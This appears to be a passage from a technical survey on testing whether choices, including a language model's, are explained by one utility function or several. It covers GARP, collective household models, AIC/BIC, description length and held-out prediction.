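Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far choices fall short of satisfying the axiom. It is the largest number $e$, up to 1, for which the violations disappear when the analyst counts $x_t$ as preferred to $x_s$ only if $p_t \cdot x_s \le e\,(p_t \cdot x_t)$. The household above scores 0.8. The index is lenient because removing one link is enough to break a cycle. If the second purchase had been 3.5 packets of tea and 3 of coffee, it would have cost $9.50 in the first week, and the index would be 0.95. Andrews points out that the index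 can equal 1 when the axiom fails, if two bundles cost the same at one set of prices. Drawing the prices at random avoids such ties.

### Two people with shifting weights

In the collective model, each member of the household has their own utility function, and together they reach an efficient outcome, meaning that no affordable alternative would make one better off without making the other worse off. In week $t$, they act as if they were maximising

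$$U_1 + \mu_t U_2,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the second member's bargaining weight. Since a fixed weight gives a single utility function, the couple can violate GARP only if the weight varies, for example with prices, wages or who brings in the money.

Suppose one partner cares only about tea and the other only about coffee. The purchases above would then mean that the tea drinker controlled 20% of the budget in the first week and 80% in the second. Both outcomes are efficient, since more tea for one partner means less coffee for the other. A change in bargaining power would therefore explain the violation of GARP.

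Many such changes would not violate GARP. At these prices, the couple violates it only if the tea drinker's share is at most a third in the first week and at least two-thirds in the second. A change from 40% to 60% passes the test, and so does a change of any size in the opposite direction.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived a condition on how demand responds to small price changes. Let the matrix $S$ record the effect of each price on the demand for each good, after compensating the household for the change in its cost of living. For a single chooser, $S$ is symmetric, so the price of coffee affects the demand for tea exactly as the price of tea affects the demand for coffee. For a couple,

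$$S = \Sigma + u v^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $v$ describes how each price shifts bargaining power, and $u$ describes how purchases change when power shifts. Bargaining power is a single number, so every price that affects it moves purchases along the same line, $u$. With four goods or fewer, any asymmetry that the budget allows can take this form, so it takes at least five goods for an asymmetry to count against the model.

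In Canadian spending surveys, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They could not reject the collective condition for couples. But these tests assume a particular formula for demand, so a wrong formula could also cause a rejection.

### A collective test without formulas

*The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) removed the need for a formula. Its test uses only prices and the household's total purchases, with no record of who consumed what. If the household bought one bundle when it could have afforded another, at least one member must have preferred the purchased bundle. The analyst tries every way of assigning these preferences to the two members and checks each for efficiency. For example, if one member prefers bundle $x_s$ to $x_t$ and the other prefers $x_r$ to $x_t$, then $x_t$ must not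 have cost more than $x_s$ and $x_r$ together. Otherwise the household could have bought both bundles instead and made both members better off.

The data can reject bargaining only if they include at least three goods and three observations. With two goods, the tea drinker and the coffee drinker could have made any purchases that use up the budget. With two observations, one partner might have made all the decisions in the first week and the other in the second.

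Suppose the household also buys cocoa and has $30 a week. Over three weeks, each of the three drinks takes a turn costing $3 a packet while the other two cost $1, and the household always buys 10 packets of the expensive one. Each week, it could have bought both of the other weeks' bundles for $20. At least one partner must therefore have liked that week's bundle better than either of the others, or both partners could have been better off with the other two bundles. Two partners can't have three different favourites between them, so the collective model fails. A household of three could pass if each member preferred a different drink. In general, a model with $m$ members can't fail on data with only $m$ goods or $m$ observations, so an analyst needs more than $m$ of each to test it.

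Computing the test is much harder than checking GARP. Each comparison between two purchases has three possible explanations (one member preferred the chosen bundle, the other did, or both did), which gives up to $3^{T^2}$ combinations for $T$ observations, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$ for eight observations. Talla Nobibon and Spieksma (2010) proved in *On the complexity of testing the Collective Axiom of Revealed Preference* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Revealed Preference Tests of Collectively Rational Consumption Behavior* provides exact algorithms for medium-sized datasets and an approximate search for large ones. If the approximate search finds a valid assignment, the data are consistent with the model, but if it finds none, the model may still fit.

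*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) applied the collective test to Russian households, each observed eight times between 1994 and 2003, with purchases divided into 21 goods. All 108 single people satisfied GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples violated it. All the couples passed the collective test. Cherchye and colleagues took the singles' consistency as evidence that individual tastes were stable, so they attributed the couples' violations to shifts in bargaining power. A single shift could explain the violations of seven couples, because their data split into two consecutive periods that each satisfy GARP.

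The difference between singles and couples is too large to be chance. All 148 couples passed the collective test, but this is weak evidence for the collective model because at most 10 of them could have failed. The 117 couples who satisfied GARP were certain to pass the collective test too. For the other 31, Cherchye and colleagues saved computing time by dropping observations that could play no part in a rejection. This left 21 of those couples with only two observations, and a rejection requires at least three.

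### Whether couples have the same preferences as singles

If people keep their preferences when they form a couple, those preferences can be measured while they are single. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested a version of this assumption, that single and partnered people have the same mix of preferences. He used three goods and three periods, which give 64 possible patterns of revealed preference for a single person and 512 for a couple. Combining a couple with a single man and a single woman gives 2,097,152 configurations. The couple is collectively rational in 475,136 of them, but in only 2,996 if the partners must also have the preferences that the two singles revealed. Hubner then used Kitamura and Stoye's test to check whether any mixture of those 2,996 configurations could reproduce the observed frequencies.

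The test clearly rejected the assumption in the Dutch data, which covered 605 couples and 463 singles (p = 0.000). At the 5% level, it also rejected the assumption for two of ten combinations of years in Russia and for four of ten periods in Spain, where each sample contained at most 15 singles. A rejection doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed when they found a partner, since people with certain tastes may be more likely to live alone.

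A researcher could avoid this problem with language models by fitting a utility function to each of two models separately, then having the two models agree on how to spend a shared budget. The researcher could then check whether the two fitted utilities, combined using some bargaining weight, explain the joint choices.

### The fewest utility functions that fit

The economists Crawford and Pendakur developed a related method that counts types of chooser. It looks for the smallest number of groups into which the choosers can be divided so that each group's pooled choices satisfy GARP, which means one utility function could explain them. Any valid grouping gives an upper limit on that number. If the pooled choices of every pair in a set of choosers violate GARP, each chooser in the set needs a separate group, so the size of the set is a lower limit.

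Comparing choosers two at a time can badly understate how many utility functions are needed to explain their choices. Suppose one person buys tea when coffee is cheaper, a second buys coffee when cocoa is cheaper, and a third buys cocoa when tea is cheaper. Suppose also that the remaining drink is too expensive each time to allow a comparison. Any two of these people could then share a utility function, but all three could not.

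*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) builds on this method by repeatedly drawing a few choices from each person, forming groups and recording how often two people end up together. Among 480 American households buying groceries over 26 months, the average pair was compatible 99% of the time when compared in isolation, but only 37% of the time in groups drawn from the whole population. In an experiment where 686 people chose between lotteries, the gap between the two measures was 0.38 with one choice per person and 0.94 with ten. More data will therefore usually split choosers into more types, so a count of types means little without the number of choices used.

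An analyst could treat each conversation with a language model, or each persona, as a separate chooser and count the types in the same way. Requiring exact consistency would be too strict, because a single random error could create a new type. Seror found that his main demographic patterns held when he allowed a 10% tolerance in the comparisons, and a similar tolerance would be sensible for sampled answers.

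The collective test can't distinguish two utility functions that compromise from two that take turns. If each choice in a set follows one or the other of two utility functions, the set passes the test, because two bargainers could let one or the other decide each time.

### Budget choices by language models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave four language models 25 budgets in a row, repeating the series 100 times for each model. In the risk task, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, one of which would pay out at random. In the giving task, it divided them between itself and someone else. These are the average efficiency scores:

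| | Risk | Giving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People, averages in earlier studies | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

An older model, GPT-3.5, averaged over 0.997 in four kinds of budget task, according to Andrews.

With scores this high, a second decision maker would explain almost nothing more. When choices satisfy GARP, one utility function accounts for all of them, so adding a second can't improve the fit. Even Llama's average of 0.953 means that, in a typical run, ignoring differences of about 5% of the budget would remove every violation. Llama and Qwen also became less consistent when all 25 questions came in one prompt, or when they had to pick from 21 listed allocations instead of typing their own. Mistakes by small models therefore seem a likelier cause of the violations than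 a shift in bargaining power.

But a high score is not good evidence against a second decision maker either. In the tea and coffee household, the tea drinker's share could vary between 40% and 60% without any pair of budgets giving an index below $\sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.98$, which is Qwen's score in the risk task. Because both tasks involved only two goods, the collective model would also fit any answers that used all the points, including random ones.

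The scores may also have been higher because each model could see its earlier answers in the conversation. Repeating the same split of points in every round gives a perfect score of 1, whatever the split. If a model put 20% into the first account throughout one conversation and 80% throughout another, both conversations would score 1. Pooling them could reveal the difference, and with the tea and coffee prices above, the pooled index would be 0.8.

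Personas can likewise each be consistent while disagreeing with one another. Wang and colleagues found that assigning a persona had no significant effect on the efficiency scores, although assigning an occupation did change the models' preferences in a separate set of games. The evidence on consistency is mixed, since Andrews cites a study in which roles such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Andrews recommends testing each role separately, which makes sense for judging rationality. Someone counting utility functions should also pool the choices from all the roles and see whether the score falls.

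How much a score means also depends on the budgets. If the tea and coffee household split its money at random each week, it would still satisfy GARP eight times in nine. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a similar example in which 82% of all possible choices from two budgets pass. Adding a third good raises this to about 95%. They prove that, for a fixed number of budgets, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. Wang and colleagues checked that random allocations scored significantly lower than all four models, so their 25 budgets were enough to detect random behaviour, but two consistent utilities with a modest shift in weights are much harder to detect.

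The collective test needs at least three goods, so it calls for more budgets with widely varying prices. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 people satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870, so a test of this size is hard to pass by luck. A language model could easily answer as many questions. The analyst could have two personas share a budget, vary which of them controls the money, and run simulated couples through the same budgets to learn how large a shift the test would detect. Andrews's summary of the evidence on language models includes tests of a single utility function but no test of the collective model.

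## Information criteria and description length as penalties for extra utilities

Two classes always fit at least as well as one utility, so an analyst needs a rule for how much better they must fit to justify the second utility. Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter. Description length is the number of bits needed to record the choices, and using it gives a similar penalty.

### AIC and BIC

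The two standard criteria are

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln\hat L + 2K, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln\hat L + K\ln N,$$

where $\ln\hat L$ is the model's highest log-likelihood, $K$ its number of free parameters and $N$ the number of observations. The model with the lower score wins.

Suppose an analyst asks a language model ten questions in each of 200 contexts, and each question offers two of ten options. A logit model with one utility has 9 free parameters. A model with two utilities has 9 for each plus a mixing weight, or 19 in all. With 2,000 choices, AIC favours adding the second utility if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 10. BIC requires a gain of more than $5\ln 2000 \approx 38.0$. With a gain of 25, AIC would favour two utilities and BIC would favour one.

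AIC and BIC have different aims, as Drton and Plummer explain in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013). AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. The fitted log-likelihood overstates this because the fit also matches accidents of the sample, and in well-behaved models the excess averages about 1 per parameter. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over its parameter values with each value weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. As data accumulate, the range of values that fit well narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Each parameter therefore multiplies the average by a factor of about $1/\sqrt N$, which subtracts $\tfrac12\ln N$ from its logarithm.

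If one of the candidate models is true, BIC will almost certainly pick the simplest true one in a large enough sample. AIC offers no such guarantee, because its penalty per parameter doesn't grow with the sample size. But the guarantee doesn't justify a penalty as high as 38.0. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, point out that a penalty growing like $\ln\ln N$ would be enough, and $\ln\ln 2000$ is only about 2. The justification for BIC's larger penalty is its link to the marginal likelihood.

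### Counting choices or contexts

If $N$ is the number of contexts (200) rather than answers (2,000), the BIC hurdle falls from 38.0 to $5\ln 200 \approx 26.5$. One reason to use 200 is that answers from the same context aren't independent if they share a class, so even an analyst who knew the class of every context would have only 200 draws from which to estimate the weight. But every answer adds information about the utilities, which supports using 2,000. Using 200 in the penalty for the weight and 2,000 in the penalty for the nine utilities gives a hurdle of 36.9.

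Large-sample theory can't settle which hurdle to use, because BIC omits any term that stays bounded as the sample grows, and with ten answers per context the two hurdles always differ by $5\ln 10 \approx 11.5$. That difference can still decide a comparison, as it did between the latent class and mixed logit models of Greene and Hensher's New Zealand drivers. An analyst should report both hurdles and treat a gain that falls between them as inconclusive.

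### When there is no second class

If a single utility produced the choices, the two-class model has no unique best parameters. The second class can have zero weight and any utilities, or the same utilities as the first class and any weight. The log-likelihood therefore has flat ridges instead of the single, roughly parabolic peak that standard theory assumes. Statisticians call such models singular. The usual likelihood-ratio test, which compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-square table, gives the wrong p-values for them.

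BIC also goes wrong, because its penalty for extra components can be too large. Drton and Plummer simulated samples of 50 to 100 numbers and calculated the marginal likelihood of a mixture of two bell curves, which has three parameters (two means and a weight). When the numbers came from two well-separated curves, twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the true distribution, fell by 2.98 for each unit of $\ln N$, close to the 3 predicted by BIC's parameter count. When the numbers came from a single curve, it fell by only 1.62, close to the 1.5 predicted by the theory of singular models. In the single-curve case, BIC's penalty for the two-curve model is twice what it should be, which helps to explain why BIC tends to find too few components.

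The bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Geoffrey McLachlan proposed in 1987, avoids the theory by simulation:

1. Fit one utility and two classes to the real choices, and record the gain in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate 999 data sets from the fitted single utility, with the same questions and the same number of contexts.
3. Fit both models to each simulated data set and record the gain.
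4. Add one to the number of simulated gains that are at least as large as the real one, and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

If 12 of the simulated gains are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.013. The simulated fits need as many random starts as the real fit. Otherwise the algorithm will often miss their best two-class solution, which makes the simulated gains and the p-value too small. A small p-value is also evidence only against the particular single-utility model that generated the simulations. If the true errors don't follow the logit formula, the test can reject a single utility even when the choices come from one.

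### The singular BIC

Drton and Plummer's own remedy is to correct the penalty. This is awkward because the right penalty for two classes depends on whether there really are two, which is what the analyst wants to know. Their singular BIC averages the possible penalties. Let $L_1$ be the approximate marginal likelihood of one class. Let $L_{22}$ be that of two classes with the penalty that is right if both exist, and $L_{21}$ the same with the penalty that is right if only one does. The singular BIC of the two-class model is the logarithm of the positive solution $x$ of

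$$x^2 + (L_1 - L_{22})\,x - L_{21}L_1 = 0.$$

The smaller penalty depends on how quickly the prior probability of being close to the truth shrinks as "close" is defined more strictly. With ten options and one true utility, the two-class model is close whenever the first class has the right nine utilities and the second has a tiny weight, whatever the second class's utilities are. This requires ten conditions instead of 19. If all weights were equally plausible beforehand, the penalty is therefore at most $5\ln N$ instead of $9.5\ln N$. The penalty for a single utility is $4.5\ln N$, so the extra penalty for the second class drops from 38.0 to at most 3.8. Solving the equation shows that the singular BIC favours two classes once the gain exceeds about 4.5, an even lower threshold than AIC's.

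This leniency depends on the prior, and the penalty is larger if the prior makes nearly empty classes implausible. Drton and Plummer warn that the choice of prior can matter a great deal when each component has several parameters, as a utility function does. Their clearest success is on a different singular problem, finding the rank of a matrix in a regression. With 300 observations and a true rank of 5, ordinary BIC chose a rank of 3 or 4 in virtually all of 200 simulations, while the singular version was usually right. With 1,000 observations, both were nearly perfect.

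Robert and Rousseau object that the method requires mathematical knowledge of each model in advance, so it loses the convenience that made BIC popular. Since the prior matters anyway, they ask why the analyst shouldn't just compute the marginal likelihood. They also note that the theory requires parameters to stay within a bounded range. This limits the method here because the fitted utility gap grows towards infinity when a language model always picks the same option. For an analyst with ten options and a few hundred contexts, the bootstrap is probably safer, since it needs neither a prior nor a formula for the penalty.

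### Counting bits

Description length treats a model as a way of compressing the data. If a model gives an event probability $p$, an efficient code records that event in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A choice predicted with 80% confidence takes 0.32 bits if the prediction is right and 2.32 if it is wrong. A model with more parameters may shorten the record of the choices, but the parameters also take up space, which can be counted in several ways.

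A **two-part code** encodes the parameters first and then the choices. Too much precision in the parameters wastes bits, while too little makes the predictions worse. The best precision is about $1/\sqrt N$, which takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits per parameter. This is the same as BIC's penalty, except that BIC uses natural logarithms and so measures information in nats. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the 38.0 nats into 54.8 bits.

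A **predictive code** encodes each choice using a prediction from the earlier ones, without encoding any parameters. A complicated model is penalized because its poor early predictions lengthen the code. For a single pair, a simple rule is to predict the parrot with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after it has won $k$ of $n$ choices. For latent classes, the analyst would predict one whole context at a time and refit the model after each. This works for singular models because it doesn't require counting parameters, but the result depends somewhat on the order of the contexts, so it is best to average over several orders.

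**Normalised maximum likelihood** charges a model for how well it could have fitted any data at all:

$$-\log_2 \hat L(y) + \log_2 \sum_{z} \hat L(z).$$

Here $\hat L(y)$ is the model's best likelihood for the actual choices $y$, and the sum runs over every possible data set $z$ of the same size. The penalty therefore depends on how well the model can fit the possible data sets, not on how many parameters it has. For 2,000 pairwise choices the sum has $2^{2000}$ terms, so for mixtures the analyst would have to approximate it.

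All three are easy to compute for one pair. The table compares them with a model of pure indifference, which has no parameters and uses one bit per choice.

| Bits needed to record the choices | Parrot wins 7 of 10 | Parrot wins 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Two-part code (approximate) | 10.5 | 91.5 |
| Predictive code | 10.4 | 91.3 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 11.0 | 91.9 |

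Including a utility gap between parrot and bicycle lengthens the total description after ten choices, but after a hundred it shortens the description under every code.

A second utility function is likewise worth adding only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. Suppose the 200 contexts fall into two equally common classes, and the AI has the same very decisive preferences in both, except about parrots and bicycles. It picks the parrot over the bicycle 80% of the time in one class and 20% in the other. Each context includes differently worded questions about this pair, and the answers to other questions give no information about the class. A single utility function predicts 50% for each parrot-bicycle question, so encoding each answer takes one bit. The two-class model saves bits because answers in the same context tend to agree.

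| Disputed questions per context | Expected saving over 200 contexts | AIC hurdle: 14.4 bits | BIC hurdle, 200 contexts: 38.2 bits | BIC hurdle, 2,000 choices: 54.8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | One utility | One utility | One utility |
| 2 | 19 bits | Two | One | One |
| 3 | 48 bits | Two | Two | One |
| 4 | 84 bits | Two | Two | Two |

Every row has two true utility functions, so where a criterion selects one, the data are too few to outweigh the penalty for a second. That penalty is also larger than necessary, because the second function adds a full set of nine new utilities when the two disagree about only one pair. A model that lets the classes differ only in the gap between parrot and bicycle adds two parameters instead of ten. Its BIC penalty is 11.0 bits even with 2,000 choices, so two disputed questions per context would be enough for BIC to select two functions.

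### Why more data can mean more classes

BIC is guaranteed to find the simplest true model only if one of the candidates is true. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied what happens when none is, in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*. They consider an analyst who puts a prior on the number of components and updates it as data arrive. If the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the probability of any particular number tends to zero as the data grow. The analyst keeps adding components to imitate the true shape more closely.

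In simulations, they fitted bell curves to samples of 50 to 10,000 numbers. When the numbers came from two bell curves, the estimated number of components settled at two. When they came from two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimate kept rising. It also failed to settle when just 1% of the numbers came from a Laplace distribution. With data on gene activity in mouse brain cells, the method found the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells, but found too many as the sample grew towards 3,008.

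Not all of the theorem's conditions hold for choice data:

- Small changes in the parameters must cause only small changes in the predictions. Logit models satisfy this.
- As parameters run off to infinity, the predicted distribution must become infinitely flat or infinitely spiked. Logit probabilities simply approach 0 or 1, so this holds only if the analyst caps the utilities.
- No two different mixtures, however many components they have, may give the same predictions. Ten two-way questions have only 1,024 possible sets of answers, which can't identify an unlimited number of classes.
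- The true distribution must lie outside the finite mixtures, yet mixtures must be able to come arbitrarily close to it. For a fixed list of questions this is almost impossible. Any mixture of logits, even a continuous one, matches some mixture of at most 1,024 classes. And if the choices violate regularity, as those of GPT-6 Luna did in the experiment with Apple Watches, no number of classes comes close.

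So the number of classes can grow only up to a ceiling while the questions stay fixed. For a preference that varies continuously, with ten answers per context, the ceiling is six classes. An analyst who would report three classes from 200 contexts might report five or six from many thousands. Asking more questions per context raises the ceiling. Cai and colleagues also prove that if the analyst sets a maximum number of components, the estimated number typically reaches that maximum.

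Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, cautioned that an inferred number of components is meaningful only as far as the assumed components are correct. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, are less pessimistic about samples of ordinary size. They found that wrong component shapes can inflate the number considerably, but that the resulting groups often still make sense. A simple precaution is to repeat the analysis on random subsets of 50, 100 and 200 contexts. If the number of classes is still rising at 200, it reflects the sample size more than the AI system.

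### Criteria in a vaccine experiment

Czine, Balogh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Is It Sufficient to Select the Optimal Class Number*, which used survey data to compare ways of choosing the number of classes. In the 2021 survey, 1,011 people in the Hungarian city of Debrecen each chose eight times among three hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine. The vaccines differed in country of origin, efficacy, side effects and length of protection. Some of the fitted models gave everyone in a class the same tastes, and others let tastes vary continuously within each class.

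| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC | Statistically significant parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, fixed tastes | 20 | −9,017.0 | 18,074 | 18,214 | 85% |
| 3 classes, fixed tastes | 30 | −8,653.8 | 17,368 | 17,578 | 93% |
| 4 classes, fixed tastes | 40 | −8,252.7 | 16,585 | 16,865 | 88% |
| 2 classes, varying tastes | 38 | −7,981.6 | 16,039 | 16,305 | 84% |
| 3 classes, varying tastes | 57 | −7,767.8 | 15,650 | 16,049 | 58% |
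| 4 classes, varying tastes | 76 | −7,799.1 | 15,750 | 16,282 | 63% |

AIC and BIC agree here, and among the models with fixed tastes within each class, it makes no difference whether BIC's sample size counts people or choices. Adding a third class raised the log-likelihood by 363 and adding a fourth raised it by 401, while the strictest criterion required a gain of only 45. BIC kept improving up to seven classes. But a model with two classes and varying tastes within each fit far better than the model with four fixed-taste classes, and it used two fewer parameters. The extra classes were probably capturing much continuous variation in tastes.

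Czine and colleagues also looked at the share of statistically significant parameters, which favoured three classes when tastes were fixed and two when they varied. They reasonably conclude that information criteria alone aren't sufficient, but the share of significant parameters is a doubtful replacement. It rises with the sample size, and a class of people who don't care where a vaccine comes from should have insignificant parameters for country of origin.

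Their preference for three classes with varying tastes over four has a more basic problem. The four-class model has the lower log-likelihood, although it contains the three-class model as a special case and so should fit at least as well. The algorithm almost certainly stopped at a poor solution for the four-class model, with one class holding less than 1% of people. No penalty can correct for that, so before using any criterion to compare models, an analyst should check that the log-likelihood never falls as classes are added.

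### Simplicity and decision errors

The most general measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this measure can't separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. They split behaviour into a reward function, which acts as the utility function, and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and contains all the agent's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

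Preferring the simplest pair of reward and planner doesn't help, they argue, because some absurd pairs are very simple. One has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that carries out the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 otherwise, so every action is perfectly rational. Any sensible pair also has a mirror image that takes only a few more bits to describe, in which the reward is reversed and the planner always aims for the worst outcome.

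Suppose a language model ranks the ten options one way in 60% of contexts and in the exact reverse order in the other 40%. An analyst could describe this as two opposed utility functions, or as one utility function and a planner that sometimes reverses it. Both descriptions give every set of answers the same probability, and both need only ten parameters, nine for the options' utilities and one for the weight. BIC would rightly prefer this ten-parameter model to one with two unrelated utility functions, which needs 19, but it can't determine whether the language model has one utility function or two.

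The mirror-image part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is hard to dispute. Their claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones is, as they say, a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. A sensible pair might be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the absurd pairs would be slightly longer, because they have to contain the whole behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that a sensible pair also specifies which choices are errors and how serious they are, which the absurd pairs don't need to do. Whether this information adds length depends on how easily it can be worked out from the behaviour, and nobody has shown how easily it can.

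A more practical reply is to make assumptions about the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) observes that the absurd solutions arise partly because the planner may behave arbitrarily differently in each environment. Its method assumes that the same biases operate across many tasks. This assumption still permits the mirror image, a planner that minimises the negated utility function, so the method also favours planners close to optimal.

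Experiments can also help once the analyst has made such an assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the logarithm of an agent's choice probabilities is always a reward function that fits its behaviour perfectly, much as some utility function fits any single prompt. Observing behaviour in new environments can rule out many such reward functions, and observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and how much they discount the future. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this for agents known to be rational, but argue that no number of environments is enough if the planner could be anything.

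For a language model, the necessary assumption can be modest. An analyst might decide in advance that a tendency to choose the first option is an error, whatever its cause, and include the same position term in the one-utility and two-utility models. Comparing the models' description lengths is then a fair test of the number of utilities, because treating the position bias as a preference can't shorten either one.

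## Comparing models by held-out prediction

With enough data, an analyst can fit one utility function and a mixture of several to some of the choices, then compare how well each predicts the rest. This comparison doesn't need a penalty for extra parameters. The held-out choices may share a wording or a conversation with the fitted ones, so what the comparison tests depends on which choices the analyst holds out.

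### What to hold out

| Held out | Claim that a good score supports | Main leak |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | The fit gives the right percentages for pairs already in the data | Other answers to the same question stay in the fit |
| Whole pairs | An option's utility carries over to new comparisons | The same pair stays in the fit in reverse order or another wording |
| Options | A formula predicts utilities from the options' features | Near-copies of an option stay in the fit |
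| Whole contexts | The classes and their weights describe new conversations | Contexts with the same opening text fall on both sides |
| Prompt templates | Preferences survive rewording | Light paraphrases of a held-out template stay in the fit |
| Tasks | The same utilities guide other behaviour | The analyst uses results from the new task to choose the model |

Holding out single answers is almost useless at temperature zero, because a lookup table of the fitted answers would score almost perfectly. Holding out options doesn't work for models that fit a separate utility to each option, since they have no utility for a new one. It suits formulas such as Buchanan and Foster's, which calculate a portfolio's utility from its return and risk.

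Chawla and colleagues held out whole pairs. They divided the 1,225 pairs in each task into five parts, removed every answer about the pairs in one part, and predicted those answers from the rest. This keeps reversed or reworded copies of a held-out pair out of the data used to predict it. But the same four prompt wordings appear on both sides of the split, so a class that describes the effect of one wording could still improve the score.

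*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well its estimates for persona-prompted models predict held-out choices in games, then checks whether the estimates remain informative in other settings.

### Scoring the predictions

The log score is the average log-likelihood per held-out choice. Over many choices, only the true probabilities maximise it. Accuracy, which Autenrieth used to measure coherence, depends only on which option a model predicts is more likely. Suppose the AI picks a over b 95% of the time in one class and 75% in another. A mixture and a single utility both predict a, whatever the earlier answers in a context, so their accuracy is the same. The log score can still favour the mixture, because the mixture's probability for a varies between contexts.

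Some studies instead report the average probability that the model gave to the chosen option, but this rewards overconfidence. If option $a$ is chosen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. Squared error, which Chawla and colleagues used, doesn't reward overconfidence.

The log score has a different weakness, in that one confident mistake can dominate it. An option that wins all its fitted comparisons gets infinite utility, and if it then loses a held-out comparison, the score is minus infinity. An analyst can prevent this by adding the same small chance of a coin flip to both models' predictions. If that chance is 1%, no answer gets a probability below 0.5%, so the worst score for one answer is −5.3.

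To judge whether a gain could be due to chance, the analyst should add up the difference in log score within each held-out context $c$, with the context again as the unit of sampling:

$$d_c = \sum_t \left[\ln p^{\text{mix}}_{ct} - \ln p^{\text{one}}_{ct}\right], \qquad \text{SE}(\bar d) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_c (d_c - \bar d)^2}{C(C-1)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of held-out contexts. Taking differences removes the variation that arises because some contexts are harder for both models to predict. With 24 answers per context and a correlation of only 0.1 between their differences, the true standard error is 1.8 times what a formula for independent answers would give. If the analyst holds out prompt templates, each template counts as one observation, so eight templates provide only eight.

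### Where a mixture can gain

In the earlier example, two equally common classes pick a over b with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. For the first answer in a new context, the mixture predicts a with probability 0.55, as does a single utility fitted to the average. If the system picks a in three of the first four choices, the context belongs to the first class with probability of about 0.84. The mixture's prediction then rises to $0.84 \times 0.8 + 0.16 \times 0.3 \approx 0.72$, while the single utility still predicts 0.55.

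Averaged over all possible histories, seeing one earlier answer improves the log score of the next prediction by 0.032, and seeing four improves it by 0.080. Knowing the class for certain would improve it by 0.133. If an experiment scores the fifth answer in each of 200 held-out contexts, the expected gain is 0.080 with a standard error of about 0.027, so the analyst would usually detect it. Scoring only first answers would show no gain with any number of contexts.

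A mixture can also gain without any history, if it fits the marginals better. That is the only possible source of gain in Chawla and colleagues' comparison, because their mixture draws a new class for every answer. The mixture matched or beat the single utilities for most combinations of language model and task, and gained most on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. Chawla and colleagues say it helped exactly where the data had several classes, but their own estimates don't match that claim well. They found little or no gain on city populations and jokes, yet they estimated about 4.9 classes for OLMo 3 7B on populations and about 3.1 for Gemma 4 31B on jokes.

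The single-utility models also used the same noise variance for every option. A single-utility Thurstonian model with unequal variances might have predicted the held-out pairs better, so the mixture's gains don't show that it beats every single-utility model.

### Forecasts of trips and vaccine choices

In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh tested whether mixtures predict the choices of new people. One data set recorded 11,346 trips by 400 people, whose smartphones tracked whether they went by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot. In the other, 2,147 people in the UK each chose six times between free and paid versions of two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, or no vaccine. For each data set, Hess and van Cranenburgh held out a fifth of the people and fitted two models with fixed tastes and five mixtures (two mixed logits and three latent class models). The mixtures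 fitted the data used to estimate them much better, but the models with fixed tastes gave the held-out people's choices the highest average probability.

Since that measure rewards overconfidence, this was weak evidence against mixtures. A revision from November 2026, *Model fit vs prediction performance*, adds log scores and holds out each person once across five splits. These are its results for new people, from models without personal characteristics:

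| | Trips: average probability | Trips: log score | Vaccines: average probability | Vaccines: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 0.778 | −0.440 | 0.336 | −1.301 |
| Three latent classes | 0.766 | −0.443 | 0.334 | −1.290 |
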